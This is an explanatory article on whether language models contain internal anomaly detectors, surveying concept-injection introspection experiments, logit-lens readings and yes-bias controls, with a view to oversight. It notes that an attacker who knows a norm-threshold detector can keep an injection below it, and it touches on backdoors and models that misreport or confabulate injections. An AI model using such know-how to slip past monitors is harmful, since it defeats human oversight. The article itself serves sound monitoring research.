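# Internal anomaly detectors in language models and their use for monitoring

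## What it would mean for a model to detect an anomaly in itself

A large language model is a neural network that produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. It computes each prediction through many layers of arithmetic, and the numbers computed along the way are called its activations. Researchers can read and change these numbers, and some models then remark on the change. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026) told Anthropic's Claude models that a researcher might inject "thoughts" into them, and in some trials added a pattern representing a concept, such as "dust", to their activations. Claude Opus 4.1 noticed and named the concept in about a fifth of those trials.

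Something inside the network has to produce such a reply. An internal anomaly detector would be a component whose activity changes when an input, an output or an activation is irregular. People who work on AI oversight are interested in such components because one might reveal a manipulated model before anything odd appears in its text. But a correct reply is weak evidence about what produced it because of how these networks compute.

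### How a transformer computes

Almost all current language models are transformers. A transformer cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers. In OLMo 3 32B, the open model that Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026), in *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*, studied, each vector has 5,120 entries and passes through 64 layers. A layer does not replace the vector. It adds to it, as Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, set out:

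vector after the layer = vector before the layer + attention output + MLP output

This running sum is the residual stream. *Language Models Are Capable of Metacognitive Monitoring and Control* (Ji-An, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) describes it as a communication channel that components at all depths share. Whatever a component writes there stays in the sum unless a later component cancels it.

Attention heads move information between tokens. At each position, a head computes a weight for that token and every earlier one, then adds a weighted sum of the information it extracts from them to the vector at that position. The multilayer perceptron, or MLP, applies a nonlinear function to the vector at each position separately. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) gives the example of a head that brings "Golden Gate" to the position of "Bridge", where an MLP combines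 the two into a representation of the landmark. After the last layer, a matrix called the unembedding turns the vector into a score, or logit, for every token in the vocabulary. The model picks a token, appends it to the text and runs again on the longer text.

The network's layout limits where a detector could be. If someone alters the vector at layer 20 and position 50, the change can reach only later layers, at position 50 and the positions after it, so a detector anywhere else could not respond during that pass.

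Single entries of these vectors are hard to interpret because one neuron often responds to several unrelated concepts. Researchers therefore look for features, which are directions or other structures in activation space that correspond to an interpretable property. In the simplest account, a feature is a direction, and the projection of the activation onto it measures how strongly the feature is present. Barez and colleagues regard this linear account as a useful approximation that fails in some cases.

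Sparse autoencoders and transcoders find features without anyone labelling them first. A sparse autoencoder learns a large dictionary of directions and approximates each activation as a sum of a few of them. Its training penalises both poor reconstruction and the use of many directions at once. A transcoder has the same sparse bottleneck but predicts an MLP's output from the MLP's input, so its features describe what the MLP does to a vector. Barez and colleagues advise treating the result as one workable decomposition among several, so the label "anomaly" on a feature is a hypothesis that still needs to be tested by intervention.

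### Changing activations and reading them

The simplest intervention is steering. The experimenter takes a vector v that stands for a concept or a behaviour, multiplies it by a strength α and adds it to the residual stream:

h' = h + αv

Lindsey obtained v by recording the model's activations on the prompt "Tell me about" followed by a word, then subtracting the average activations for other words. The difference is roughly what is particular to that word. Concept injection means steering the model with v and asking whether it notices anything.

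In a toy network whose vectors have three entries, let h = (2, −1, 0.5), v = (0, 0.6, 0.8), which has length 1, and α = 5. Then αv = (0, 3, 4) and h' = h + αv = (2, 2, 4.5). The projection on v rises from −0.2 to 4.8, as intended. As a side effect, the vector's norm (the square root of the sum of its squared entries) also grows, from about 2.3 to about 5.3.

Rubin and colleagues' strengths can't be compared directly with Lindsey's because they use different units. Rubin and colleagues scale v to length 1 and multiply it by the typical norm of the activations at that layer, so a strength of 4 adds a vector four times as long as a typical activation. Lindsey multiplies the concept vector by the strength without rescaling it first.

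Steering shows what happens when something enters the stream. To find out what a component contributes, researchers ablate it, which means setting its output to zero or to its average, or they patch it, which means substituting the output that the same component had in a different run. They then compare some number M that summarises the behaviour:

effect = M(normal run) − M(run with the component replaced)

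For injection experiments, M could be the logit of "Yes" minus the logit of "No". Suppose M is 3 on a trial with an injection, and falls to −1 when the experimenter replaces one head's output with that head's output from a trial without an injection. The effect is 4, and the answer changes from "Yes" to "No". A large effect is good evidence that the head matters, but a small effect is weaker evidence that it doesn't, because networks often have redundant ways to produce the same result.

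The logit lens applies the unembedding matrix to the residual stream at an intermediate layer, as though the model had to answer there, without changing the network. *Detecting the Disturbance* (Hahami, Sinha and colleagues, 2025) used it on a task in which the model must say which of five sentences carried an injection. The correct answer emerged gradually between layers 4 and 20. The paper takes this to explain why injections at layer 20 or later went unreported, since too few layers remained to turn the disturbance into an answer. The lens can misread middle layers, which may store information in a form that the unembedding matrix does not fit. Recovering a token also shows only that the model could have used it, not that it did.

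### Altered activations, unusual inputs, altered messages and weights

Anomalies can have quite different origins. In concept injection, the text is ordinary, but someone has altered the model's activations from outside. Nothing in the input shows the change, so the model cannot reliably report it correctly by reading the prompt.

When the anomaly is an unusual input, the text is strange but nobody has altered the network. The text may be garbled, may be unlike anything in the training data, or may contain an odd instruction. In *Can LLMs Introspect?*, Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) began the prompt by telling the model that it was obsessed with a topic, such as sushi, and had to work it into everything. Such a prompt pushes a model towards a concept much as steering does, but through the input text.

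Tampering with messages is a different case. Developers can place text that the model did not write in the assistant's turn, which is called a prefill. *Sleight of Word Benchmark* (Cetoli, 2026) replaced every "the" in a model's answer with an unrelated word, such as "scarf", while the model was still writing. The altered words are visible in the context, and the anomaly is that they differ from what the model would have produced. To detect this, a component has to compare the two in some way, or at least register that the text is improbable.

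Weights can be tampered with too, for example to plant a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only when the prompt contains a secret trigger. This is hard for any internal detector to catch, because the tampering may have changed the detector too, and the model has no clean copy of itself for comparison. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) instead compares the suspect model with a public model assumed to be clean, using about 10,000 everyday prompts that almost certainly do not contain the trigger.

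An injected vector and a peculiar prompt may both produce activations far from the usual range. A component that responds to unusual vectors in general would respond to both, so it would detect anomalies without distinguishing interventions from other causes. A model that relied on it to report "someone altered my activations" would sometimes be wrong about the cause.

### From a trace in the activations to a verbal report

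Information about an anomaly can be present in a model's activations even if no part of the model responds to it. Rubin and colleagues distinguished these two conditions in an experiment with nine numbered sentences. They added a vector to every token of one sentence and asked the model which sentence had changed. On the same trials, they trained a linear probe, a simple classifier outside the model, to identify the sentence from the activations at the final token. Early in the model's training, after 8.4 billion tokens, the probe was right 98.3% of the time, while the model was right 11.1% of the time, the same as guessing.

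The same probe reached 37.2% on an untrained network with random weights, against 11.3% when the researchers shuffled the labels. It would be odd to say that a random network detects anything. The network carries the disturbance forward because its architecture adds and mixes vectors, and the probe detects it.

By the end of pretraining, the model itself located the injected sentence in 89.6% of trials when the vector was injected at layer 0, and in 37.7% when it was injected at layer 6. A poor score at one setting therefore doesn't prove that the model is unable to do the task in general.

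A further step is for one of the model's own components, such as a head, neuron or feature, to change its activity in response to the anomaly. In *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, Macar, Yang and colleagues (2026) describe features whose activity grows with the injected perturbation, which they call evidence carriers. Later parts of the network may not use such a response, and researchers have to intervene on the component to find out whether they do. In *A mechanistic study of language model introspection*, Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026) found one group of attention heads that influences whether a model reports a change and another that helps select the position it names. Interventions on the first group could suppress the report while the second group still supplied the location.

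The last of the four, the verbal report, is the least dependable. *Latent Introspection* (Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues, 2026) studied a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model that by default denied any injection in its replies. The logit lens nevertheless showed clear signs of detection in the residual stream, though these weakened in the final layers. Cetoli found that surprisal (how improbable the model's own next tokens were by its own prediction) rose after each swapped word in all 19 models he tested, yet fewer than 0.1% of the replies stated that a word had been replaced. This rise is a weak detector, however, because any system that predicts text should become less certain after "scarf" appears in place of "the", whether or not it has a component devoted to irregularity.

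A model can also make the opposite error and report an injection that never took place. Both a report and the absence of one are imperfect evidence of what the network has detected, which is the main reason to examine its internals.

### What would count as an internal detector

A component can reasonably be called an anomaly detector if it responds to many different anomalies and stays inactive on normal inputs, and if intervening on it changes the model's behaviour.

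Requiring a detector to respond to a range of anomalies rules out features that merely recognise content. A feature for bread responds to an injected "bread" vector, but it responds just as well to a recipe. Macar and colleagues similarly distinguish detection (reporting that something is unusual) from identification (naming the concept). Unsurprisingly, a model can output "bread" when an experimenter adds a "bread" direction in a late layer. Detection requires more, because the answer has to depend on whether the activations fit the context. The range of anomalies a component must cover depends on what it is claimed to detect. A detector of injected vectors needs to respond to many vectors, while a detector of irregularity in general should also respond to strange prompts and altered messages.

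The causal requirement rules out components that vary with the anomaly but don't affect what the model does next. The requirement also needs a check for specificity. If ablating a head stops a model from reporting injections and also stops it from answering "Yes" to any other question, the head helps produce "Yes" answers in general.

A detector's false positive rate is the share of normal cases that it wrongly flags, and its true positive rate is the share of altered cases that it flags. Neither rate means much alone. In one test by Macar and colleagues, a version of Gemma 3 27B that had only been through pretraining reported an injection in roughly 40% of the trials that contained one and in 42.3% of the trials that did not. Macar and colleagues credit a model with detection only where the true positive rate exceeds the false positive rate.

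Many detectors, including external ones, give a score instead of a yes or no. For example, some use the Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far an activation lies from the normal ones given their spread. The share of anomalies caught and the share of normal cases wrongly flagged then both depend on the threshold. Performance across all thresholds is usually summarized by the AUROC, the chance that a random anomalous case scores higher than a random normal one. Guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5. Suppose three anomalous cases score 9, 7 and 4, and three normal cases score 5, 3 and 2. The anomalous case scores higher in eight of the nine pairs, all except 4 and 5, so the AUROC is 8/9, or about 0.89. A threshold of 6 catches two of the three anomalies with no false alarms, while a threshold of 3.5 catches all three but wrongly flags one normal case.

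### Why accurate detection is not yet self-knowledge

A very simple detector can score perfectly on these measures. Singh and colleagues imagine a rule that prints "my activations were altered" whenever the norm of a vector exceeds a threshold. With a threshold of 4 in the toy network above, the rule prints nothing for the untouched vector, which has a norm of 2.3, and prints the message for the steered one, which has a norm of 5.3. If injections always raise the norm above the threshold and normal inputs never do, the AUROC is 1.

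Lindsey proposes four criteria for introspective awareness, and the rule seems to meet three. Its statement is accurate. The statement is also grounded, meaning that a different internal state would have led to a different statement, and internal, since the rule does not read the model's earlier output. The fourth criterion requires a metacognitive representation, so the model must have registered a fact about its own state instead of translating that state directly into words. Nothing in the rule obviously does this, and Lindsey says his own experiments do not directly demonstrate it either.

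One can test what the rule tracks with cases where a large norm and an intervention don't occur together. An ordinary token might have the vector (4, 3, 1), with a norm of 5.1, and the rule would flag an alteration that never occurred. Or an experimenter might add (−2, 0, 0) to the original h, giving (0, −1, 0.5) with a norm of 1.1, and the rule would miss the intervention. These errors show that the rule measures only the vector's length. Singh and colleagues would take more seriously a feature that passed such tests, generalised across the kinds of abnormality it supposedly stands for, and fed into other processes as information about the model's own state, for instance by making its answers more cautious. They regard even that as evidence that later findings could overturn, partly because philosophers disagree about what makes one state a representation of another.

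How much this matters depends on the detector's purpose. Someone who hopes to trust a model's account of its own reasoning needs the stronger property, which a norm rule doesn't provide. A norm rule may be good enough for an alarm as long as tampering lengthens the vectors, though an attacker who knows the threshold can choose an injection that stays below it.

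## Experiments in which models report changes to their activations

Lindsey asked the model whether a concept had been injected into its activations, and counted a detection only if the model reported the injection before naming the concept, so it couldn't succeed just by naming the concept. Other groups have since repeated the experiment on open models, with more concepts, different prompts, and injections that stop before the question.

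### The experiment on Claude

Lindsey tested nine Claude models then in public use, from Claude 3 Haiku to Opus 4.1, and unreleased variants that Anthropic had trained to avoid refusals. Lindsey computed the vectors from a random list of 50 words, applying the subtraction described earlier to activations at the last token before the model's reply.

In the prompt, a researcher says he can inject "thoughts" into the model's mind and will do so on half of the trials. After the model briefly acknowledges this, the researcher announces trial 1 and asks whether it detects an injected thought and, if so, what the thought is about. On injection trials, the experimenters add the vector to the residual stream at one layer, from the line break before "Trial 1" to the end of the reply. Control trials use the same text without the vector.

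Claude Sonnet 4 then graded the replies. To count as a success, a reply had to be coherent, answer yes, name the right concept, and claim detection before using the concept's name. This ordering rule excludes replies in which the model could have found the evidence in its own text. In one such reply, Opus 4.1 denied any injection, called its mental state "my typical amphitheaters", then noticed the odd word and changed its answer.

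Opus 4 and 4.1 did best, succeeding in about 20% of injection trials at the best strength and the best layer, which was about two thirds of the way through the network. Lindsey chose these settings after trying many, so the rate at an arbitrary setting is lower. Weak injections usually went unreported. Strong ones dominated the reply. With the "vegetables" vector, the model wrote that fruits and vegetables were good for it. In other failures, the vector influenced the text even though the model reported no injection. With the "ocean" vector, Opus 4.1 wrote that it detected nothing and that the ocean remained calm.

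None of the production models claimed an injection in 100 control trials. If the trials are independent, this result is still compatible with a true false positive rate of up to about 3%, far below 20%. Some of the variants trained to avoid refusals raised many more false alarms.

### What a success is meant to establish

Lindsey's four criteria for introspective awareness (accuracy, grounding, internality and metacognitive representation) explain several details of this design. Accuracy alone is weak evidence of introspection, since a model can correctly call itself a transformer because it learned this from its training data. Injection tests grounding directly by changing the state that the model describes. The rule about the order of words follows from internality, which excludes conclusions the model draws from its own earlier output.

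Lindsey's example for the fourth criterion, metacognitive representation, is a model whose neurons an experimenter stimulates so that it tends to say "love". When asked what it is thinking about, the model may begin "I am thinking about" and then produce "love" because that is now the most likely next word. The sentence is true, but nothing in the network registered the state before the word came out. This shortcut is less useful when the question is whether there is an unexpected thought, because a vector for "love" has no obvious connection to the word "yes". Some internal step has to turn the vector's presence into an affirmative answer. Lindsey treats this as indirect evidence only.

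The injected vector could lead the model to answer "yes" without the model detecting the injection. For example, the model might claim an injection because doing so lets it talk about the concept. Lindsey tried a prompt that invited the model to discuss any concept it liked if it detected nothing, and Opus 4.1 still succeeded in 18% of 50 trials. The vectors also did not produce more affirmative answers to unrelated questions that normally get a "no", although later researchers have disputed how much such controls can rule out.

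He also tested whether the model was mistaking the injection for text it had read. He injected an unrelated concept over the tokens of a sentence, then asked the model, in separate runs, to repeat the sentence or to say what word it was thinking about. A grader matched the word to a list of ten, so chance was 10%. All the models did both tasks correctly well above chance, so the injected concept had evidently not overwritten the sentence. Opus 4.1 did best when he injected the concept at the same layer as before.

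The results depend heavily on whether the set-up is explained to the model. When Lindsey asked Opus 4.1 only whether it was experiencing anything unusual, injecting a concept raised the share of affirmative answers from 20% to 42%, but only 2 of the 50 replies suggested that the model had identified the concept. A model that reports injections when told to look for them may therefore seldom do so otherwise.

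### An anomaly detector as an explanation

Lindsey, too, regards naming the concept as the easy part and thinks the model's initial "yes" needs explaining. He suggests that the network may contain a mechanism that becomes active when activations deviate from their expected values in a given context.

A single neuron could do this for one direction. Let b be the normal activation vector, v the direction to watch and t a threshold, and let the neuron compute

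activity = max(0, v · (h − b) − t)

In the toy network from the previous section, if b is the untouched vector (2, −1, 0.5), v is still (0, 0.6, 0.8) and t is 1, the neuron's activity is 0 for the untouched vector. It is 4 for the steered vector (2, 2, 4.5), which lies 5 units further along v. An MLP layer with many such neurons could detect changes along many directions at once.

If b were fixed, a neuron that detects the "bread" direction would activate on every recipe, so the real mechanism has to adjust the expected value to the prompt. Lindsey also points out that no model was exposed to concept injection during training. Any such detector must therefore have developed for some other purpose.

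He also tested other kinds of vectors. Opus 4.1 reported nothing until random vectors were as long as a concept vector at strength 8, and then it reported something in only 9 of 100 trials. Concept vectors worked at strength 2. The simple norm rule discussed earlier would not produce this difference, because it would treat vectors of equal length alike. Reversed concept vectors, which have no obvious meaning, worked about as well as ordinary ones at strength 4, though the words the model named for them followed no discernible pattern. So the mechanism seems to be more sensitive along some directions than others, and it can respond even when the model has no sensible name for the vector.

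### Other concepts, prompts and dialogue formats

Fifty words and a few prompts are a narrow basis for a general claim. Macar and colleagues tested 500 concepts, Lindsey's 50 and 450 more from 20 categories, with 100 injection trials each. They mainly used Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google, and injected the concepts at layer 37 of 62 with a strength of 4.

Gemma reported an injection in 38.2% of trials on average. This isn't directly comparable with Lindsey's 20%, because Gemma's figure includes replies that named the wrong concept or none. When Gemma reported an injection, it named the right concept 47% to 66% of the time, depending on how detectable the concept was. Multiplying these rates suggests that Gemma both detected the injection and named the concept in roughly 18% to 25% of trials, about the same as Opus.

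Detection rates varied widely between concepts. Gemma reported 55 of the concepts in at least 90% of trials and never reported 63 others. It reported "garlic" in every trial and also detected "thunderstorms" and "scorpions" easily. The concepts it never reported included "karma", "silk" and "irony", even though the "irony" vector affected the wording of a reply in which the model compared itself to a character in a philosophical joke. Opus 4.1, by contrast, did best on abstract nouns such as "justice" and "betrayal", so the two models are sensitive to different sets of directions.

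Macar and colleagues also varied the prompt in seven ways, on both Gemma and Qwen3-235B, a larger open model from Alibaba.

| Prompt | What the model is told | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Original | Half of the trials contain an injection | Moderate detection, no false positives |
| Alternative | If it detects nothing, it may discuss a concept of its choice | Moderate detection, no false positives |
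| Skeptical | Only 20% of trials contain an injection (in fact 50%), so it should be cautious | Moderate detection, no false positives |
| Anti-reward | Detection earns a reward, but naming any concept brings a penalty | Moderate detection, no false positives |
| Structured | It must answer in a rigid yes-or-no format | Much less detection in Gemma, but not in Qwen |
| Unprompted | Nothing about injections, only a question about anything unusual | Less detection, more false positives |
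| Hints | Injections resemble strong associations, or a word on the tip of the tongue | Less detection, more false positives |

The anti-reward prompt is the most informative of these because it tests whether the model claims detection only as a pretext for talking about garlic. A penalty for mentioning garlic should remove that incentive, yet the reports continued. The two prompts that failed are a problem for using such reports in monitoring, because one of them, the unprompted version, is the closest to ordinary use.

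The third set of tests changed the format of the dialogue. With the standard chat template, Gemma raised no false alarms. It also raised none when the researchers presented the conversation as plain text, gave the job of detecting to the "user" instead of the assistant, or left out the roles, but it detected injections less often in all three cases. In two other formats, the model confabulated, or made up, injections. In one, a researcher named Alice questioned an AI named Bob. The other asked for a scene in which an AI reports on its internal state. A story about such an AI is more interesting if the AI finds something, which may be why the text stopped reflecting the activations.

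With the original prompt, Macar and colleagues found no false positives in trials numbered 1 to 10, but some higher trial numbers triggered them. For instance, announcing "Trial 30" reliably led Gemma to report a thought about apples.

### Injections that affect only earlier text

In all these experiments the vector is still present while the model writes its answer, so it might push the answer towards "yes" directly. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues removed it before asking the question. Their method relies on how transformers store earlier text. In each layer, attention heads compute a key and a value for each token. The key determines how much weight later tokens give to that token, and the value is the information they receive from it. Software caches the keys and values so that it needn't recompute them for every new token.

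Pearson-Vogel and colleagues mainly used Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, which has 64 layers. They ran an opening exchange with fixed wording through the model while adding a concept vector at layers 21 to 42. They then stopped adding the vector, kept the altered cache, and added a second message asking whether the model detected an injection. They began the reply with "The answer is" and measured the probability that the next word would be "yes".

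The text before the answer is identical whether or not a vector was injected, so the model can't detect the injection by reading its own output. The injection has also ended by the time the question is asked. Any difference in the answer must therefore come from traces that the vector left in the cached keys and values.

With a plain prompt, those traces hardly affected the answer. The probability of "yes" was 0.2% without an injection and 0.3% with one, averaged over nine concepts. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues then added a document that explains how cached keys and values carry information forward, and that quotes the abstract of Lindsey's paper. The probability rose to 39.9% with an injection and only to 0.8% without one. They summarise such pairs as a balanced accuracy, in which guessing scores 50%:

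accuracy = ½ × (P("yes") with injection + P("no") without injection)

This gives ½ × (0.3% + 99.8%), or about 50%, for the plain prompt and ½ × (39.9% + 99.2%), or just under 70%, for the prompt with the document.

Results from the other prompts make it less clear that accurate information lets the model use an ability it already had. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues combined four descriptions of the intervention with six choices of document, including none, for 24 conditions. In one description, they wrongly told the model that the researcher had fine-tuned its weights. This scored 84%, higher than the correct description with the same document, which fits Singh and colleagues' finding that models can't reliably tell altered activations from a matched change to the prompt. In another description, they said vaguely that something would make a concept more salient. This also scored 84%, with a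 page of meaningless Latin filler in place of the document. However, a model could answer the vague question just because the concept was prominent, without detecting any tampering.

Larger models responded differently to the document. With it in the prompt, Qwen2.5-72B was 88.6% accurate. In Llama 3.3 70B, the document cut accuracy from 75.2% to 37.9%, mostly because the model now claimed an injection in 97% of the trials without one. Detection rates therefore depend on both the model and the prompt, and a prompt that helps one model can make another much less accurate.

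The cache also held information about which concept had been injected. The researchers gave the Qwen 32B model a shuffled, numbered list of the nine concepts and read the probability it assigned to each number. They scored these probabilities with mutual information, which measures how much information the answer gives about the injected concept. Guessing would score zero, and perfect identification would score log₂ 9, or 3.17 bits. The explanatory document raised the score from 0.61 to 1.05 bits, and the best of the 24 conditions reached 1.66. In that condition, the model picked "programming" 99.9% of the time when it was the right answer, but never identified "cats" or "bread".

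In a preliminary test more relevant to AI safety, Pearson-Vogel and colleagues injected a direction that separates the Qwen model from a version made broadly misaligned by fine-tuning. This raised "yes" answers about injection by only 2 percentage points on average, compared with 16.6 points for ambiguous control questions such as whether pineapple belongs on pizza. They do not count this as detection. Success at detecting injected concepts such as "programming" or "truth" is therefore little reason to expect a model to report the changes an overseer would most want to know about.

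### A signal that weakens in the last layers

The near-zero result for the plain prompt describes only the last layer's output. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues also applied the logit lens at each layer to measure how strongly the network favoured "yes". Although the injection ended at layer 42, the readings with and without it did not diverge until about layer 48. The gap was widest around layers 58 to 62, where the probability of "yes" approached 100% on injection trials. That probability dropped sharply over the final two or three layers. The larger Qwen and Llama models showed the same late drop.

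Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, found a similar pattern in much larger models with Lindsey's original procedure, in which the vector stays on. They tested Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B with 821 concepts. Counting only coherent replies, Qwen reported 3.6% to 53.9% of injections, depending on the layer, and Llama reported 4.3% to 31.7%. Both did best at layer 30, near the early end of the range tested. But at many layers Qwen was just as likely to say that another model had received an injection, so the highest rates overstate what it detects about itself. Neither model raised a false alarm, but with only 30 control trials for Qwen and 50 for Llama, their actual false-alarm rates could still be several per cent.

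Their most useful measurement for this question comes from the trials in which the model answered "No". Using Lindsey's 50 concepts, they tracked the ratio of the probability of "yes" to that of "no" through the layers. In the middle layers after the injection, this ratio was often 10 to 1,000 times higher than on control trials, and it fell again towards the last layers. Even a 1,000-fold increase may not change the answer, since it would raise odds of 1 to 100,000 for "yes" to only 1 to 100.

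The logit lens can misread middle layers, so the near-100% values from the Qwen 32B model shouldn't be taken as the probability that the model assigned to an injection. But an error in the lens alone would not explain why the readings differ between runs with identical text. A general push towards "yes" is also an unlikely explanation, because Lederman and Mahowald found that injection lowered the ratio on unrelated questions with the answer "no". The readings don't show whether the network recognises an injection or merely carries its effects forward. Lederman and Mahowald raise this objection to the concept readings from the cache, and Pearson-Vogel and colleagues accept it.

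The reason the signal weakens is unclear. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues propose that training on human feedback may discourage models from claiming unusual abilities, that ordinary text contains few such claims, or that the question is so unfamiliar that the model defaults to a cautious "no". They did not test these explanations. Macar and colleagues have evidence for the first and identify late features that promote "No" by default as a candidate mechanism.

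### Later results

Most of the models in these experiments date from 2025 or earlier, and Lindsey ran his experiments before the release of Claude Sonnet 4.5. Work published since then has added new kinds of tests but done less to settle what the results mean. *Did I See It or Think It?* (2026) adds an image to every trial and asks a vision-language model to name both the main object in the image and any injected thought. The order of the two answers varies by condition, and some versions of the prompt also state that an injected thought is separate from the image. Lindsey used sentences to check whether a model confuses an injection with its input, and this design extends that check to images.

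Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) studies what Claude can report about its ordinary processing, not whether it can detect tampering. It describes a small set of internal patterns, each linked to a word, that Claude can report and change on request. Claude is less able to report patterns outside this set. If the same limit applies to injected vectors, a detector that relies on verbal reports would miss changes outside the set, even large ones.

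In the broadest recent check, *LLM Introspection*, Shiller (2026) reran existing versions of the experiment on a wide range of models and tested whether non-introspective factors could explain the results. He calls the results "fairly messy" and concludes that these factors account for much of the apparent success in open models. He thinks the most plausible candidates for real introspection are proprietary models whose activations outsiders can't alter, so he puts the burden on researchers inside the companies to show that their models are different.

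## Control experiments on what the models are detecting

An injected vector might make a model more likely to answer "Yes" to every question, including whether humans can breathe underwater. To test for this, several groups have injected concepts and then asked the model questions unrelated to the injection.

### A general push towards "yes"

In *Detecting the Disturbance*, Hahami and colleagues injected a vector over one sentence in the prompt of Llama 3.1 8B and asked the model whether it had detected an injected thought there. They recorded the logit of "YES" minus the logit of "NO". Without an injection, this difference was −3.96, a clear preference for "NO", so they scored each answer by how the injection changed the difference. By this measure, the model was right 97.3% of the time when the vector was injected at layer 0 at the highest strength, which raised the difference by 3.19.

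They then kept the injection but asked factual questions whose answer is "no", and the difference rose by 3.22. Across all 40 combinations of layer and strength, the shifts on the two kinds of question correlated at 0.999, and the shift on the detection question was on average 0.01 logits smaller than on the control. The yes-or-no question therefore gives no evidence that this model detects the injection. *Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)* (2026) describes the same problem in small models and replaces the question with tasks that a bias towards "yes" cannot affect.

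In *Introspection or confusion?*, Godet found a similar pattern in a 22-billion-parameter Mistral model and in smaller Qwen and Llama models. The injected vector was the difference between a greeting in capitals and the same greeting in ordinary type, and the control question was whether the model believed that 1+1=3. As the injection strength increased, the preference for "Yes" rose in the same way on both questions. At a strength of about 6, however, the model answered "Yes" to the injection question and "No" to the control question, so counting only the answers would have suggested that it had detected the injection.

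The reason is that probabilities are not proportional to logits. If d is the logit of "Yes" minus the logit of "No", and the model can give only these two answers, then

P("Yes") = 1 / (1 + e^(−d))

Suppose d starts at −3 for the injection question and at −10 for the sum, and the injection adds 4 to both. The probability of "Yes" rises from 5% to 73% on the first question, but only from 0.005% to 0.25% on the second. Lindsey's control on Claude compared how often the model said "yes", so it could have missed a shift of this kind.

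*Introspection or entropy?* extends the comparison to 14 open models from five families, using 50 concepts. It subtracts the logit shift on factual questions from the shift on the detection question. The difference averaged 0.013 (95% confidence interval −0.138 to 0.163) but varied widely between models, from +4.14 for a Qwen model with 1.7 billion parameters to −2.83 for one with 32 billion.

According to the post, an injection makes the model less certain, which moves any strong preference towards zero. A simple bias would instead add the same amount to every d. For two questions with d = −8 and d = +8, a bias of 4 gives −4 and +12, while halving the certainty gives −4 and +4. The two explanations differ only on questions that the model normally answers with "yes", so the author asked the model whether the Earth is round and whether the trial was a control trial with no injection. Across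 questions, the starting value of d largely predicted the shift, as it should if injections reduce certainty.

Results for individual models were less orderly. The injection made Qwen-14B more likely to call the trial a control trial, and pushed Gemma-1B towards "yes" on everything. Hahami and colleagues' figures don't fit well either, because from layer 8 onwards their injections on average moved Llama's preference for "NO" slightly further from zero. Injection probably affects answers in more than one way. If the size of the shift depends on the starting value of d, a factual question is a fair control only when it starts from about the same value as the detection question. Large scores for single models, positive or negative, may partly reflect a mismatch in starting values.

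A member of Pearson-Vogel's team replied that the post's experiment left the vector on while the model answered, which itself adds noise. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues switch the vector off before asking the question. The team also says the confusion depends on the vector's strength. With the vector scaled up 500 times, Qwen 32B also answered "yes" to half of the control questions, but this did not happen at 20 times. Noise can therefore produce a "yes", but it does not necessarily explain every "yes" at moderate strengths.

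### Controls on larger models

Lederman and Mahowald tried two kinds of control on Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B. The simpler one used 20 yes-or-no questions, such as whether Australia is larger than Asia. They asked each question 750 times, with injections at different layers and strengths. For each model, the share of "yes" answers stayed below 3% on all but one of the questions it normally answered with "no". Qwen's exception was whether it had a special interest in fruits (22.7%), and Llama's was whether snakes have eyelids (11.2%).

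Blunt factual questions are easy to resist, so they also wrote questions that imitate the injection prompt. In one, they told Qwen that a researcher could give it the sensation of having hands, and would do so on half of the trials. With a concept vector injected at layer 30 and strength 6, Qwen said 29% of the time that it could feel its hands. In another, they asked whether Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow's mind. Qwen always said no without an injection, but said yes in 16.3% of coherent replies with one at the same layer and strength.

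At the same layers, Qwen reported injections into itself more often than either of these, in roughly 30% to 60% of trials. The controls therefore don't explain the whole effect, but the unexplained part is much smaller than the raw rates. The effect also depends on the layer. Qwen's detection rate, averaged over injection strengths, fell from its peak at layer 30 to 22.7% at layer 75. Llama's was 28.7% at layer 40 and reached its lowest value at layer 70.

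In the control that is hardest to interpret, Lederman and Mahowald showed Qwen a transcript of a researcher putting the injection question to a different AI, and asked whether that AI had received an injection. The transcript gave no evidence either way. When the experimenters injected a vector into Qwen itself, it answered yes about as often as in the ordinary test at many layers. It reported its own injections much more often only at some early layers.

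In an earlier version of the paper, the authors took this early-layer gap as evidence that the model has direct access to its own state, but they have since lost confidence in that reading. The third-person prompt is much longer because it includes a transcript, so they wrote equally long prompts in which the transcript showed a conversation with "yourself". Reports at the early layers fell to about the third-person level, which suggests that length had produced most of the gap. With a short prompt about another model called "Chat", third-person reports rose well above those for the long version, though they often remained below Qwen's reports about itself. The authors think this remaining gap supports direct access, but they trust it less because small changes in wording matter so much and the prompt gives "Chat" an unfamiliar role.

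This matters for some of their other results because they used the third-person rate to choose the layers for several later tests. A low third-person rate may only mean that a long prompt suppressed the answer. However, a "yes" about another model doesn't prove that nothing inside Qwen responded to the injection, since a component that registers an irregularity but carries no information about its source could produce the same mistake.

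A test that finds no detection may also be too insensitive to find it. *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026) addresses this by running its procedure on a model trained to report steering, which should pass. The trained model scored a d′ of 5.15 on directions it had not seen in training. This measure comes from signal detection theory:

d′ = z(true positive rate) − z(false positive rate)

Here z converts a rate into standard deviations of a bell curve. A d′ of 5.15 corresponds to catching 99.5% of injections with 0.5% false alarms. The formula corrects for a model that says "yes" too readily on all trials. It does not correct for an injection that itself makes the model readier to say "yes", because that effect is absent from trials without an injection. Researchers therefore still need to ask the model unrelated questions during an injection.

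### Asking where the injection is

Hahami and colleagues ran two further tests on Llama 3.1 8B, the model that failed their yes-or-no control. Both required the model to choose between numbered sentences, so a bias towards "yes" could not help it. In the first test, they injected the same concept into two sentences at different strengths and asked which injection was stronger. They then swapped the strengths so that a preference for the first sentence would cancel out. With strengths of 3 and 7 at layer 3, the model was right 83% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. In the second test, the model had to identify which of ten sentences contained the injection. Its accuracy reached 88% for injections at layer 2 and fell to 10%, the rate expected from guessing, for injections after layer 8.

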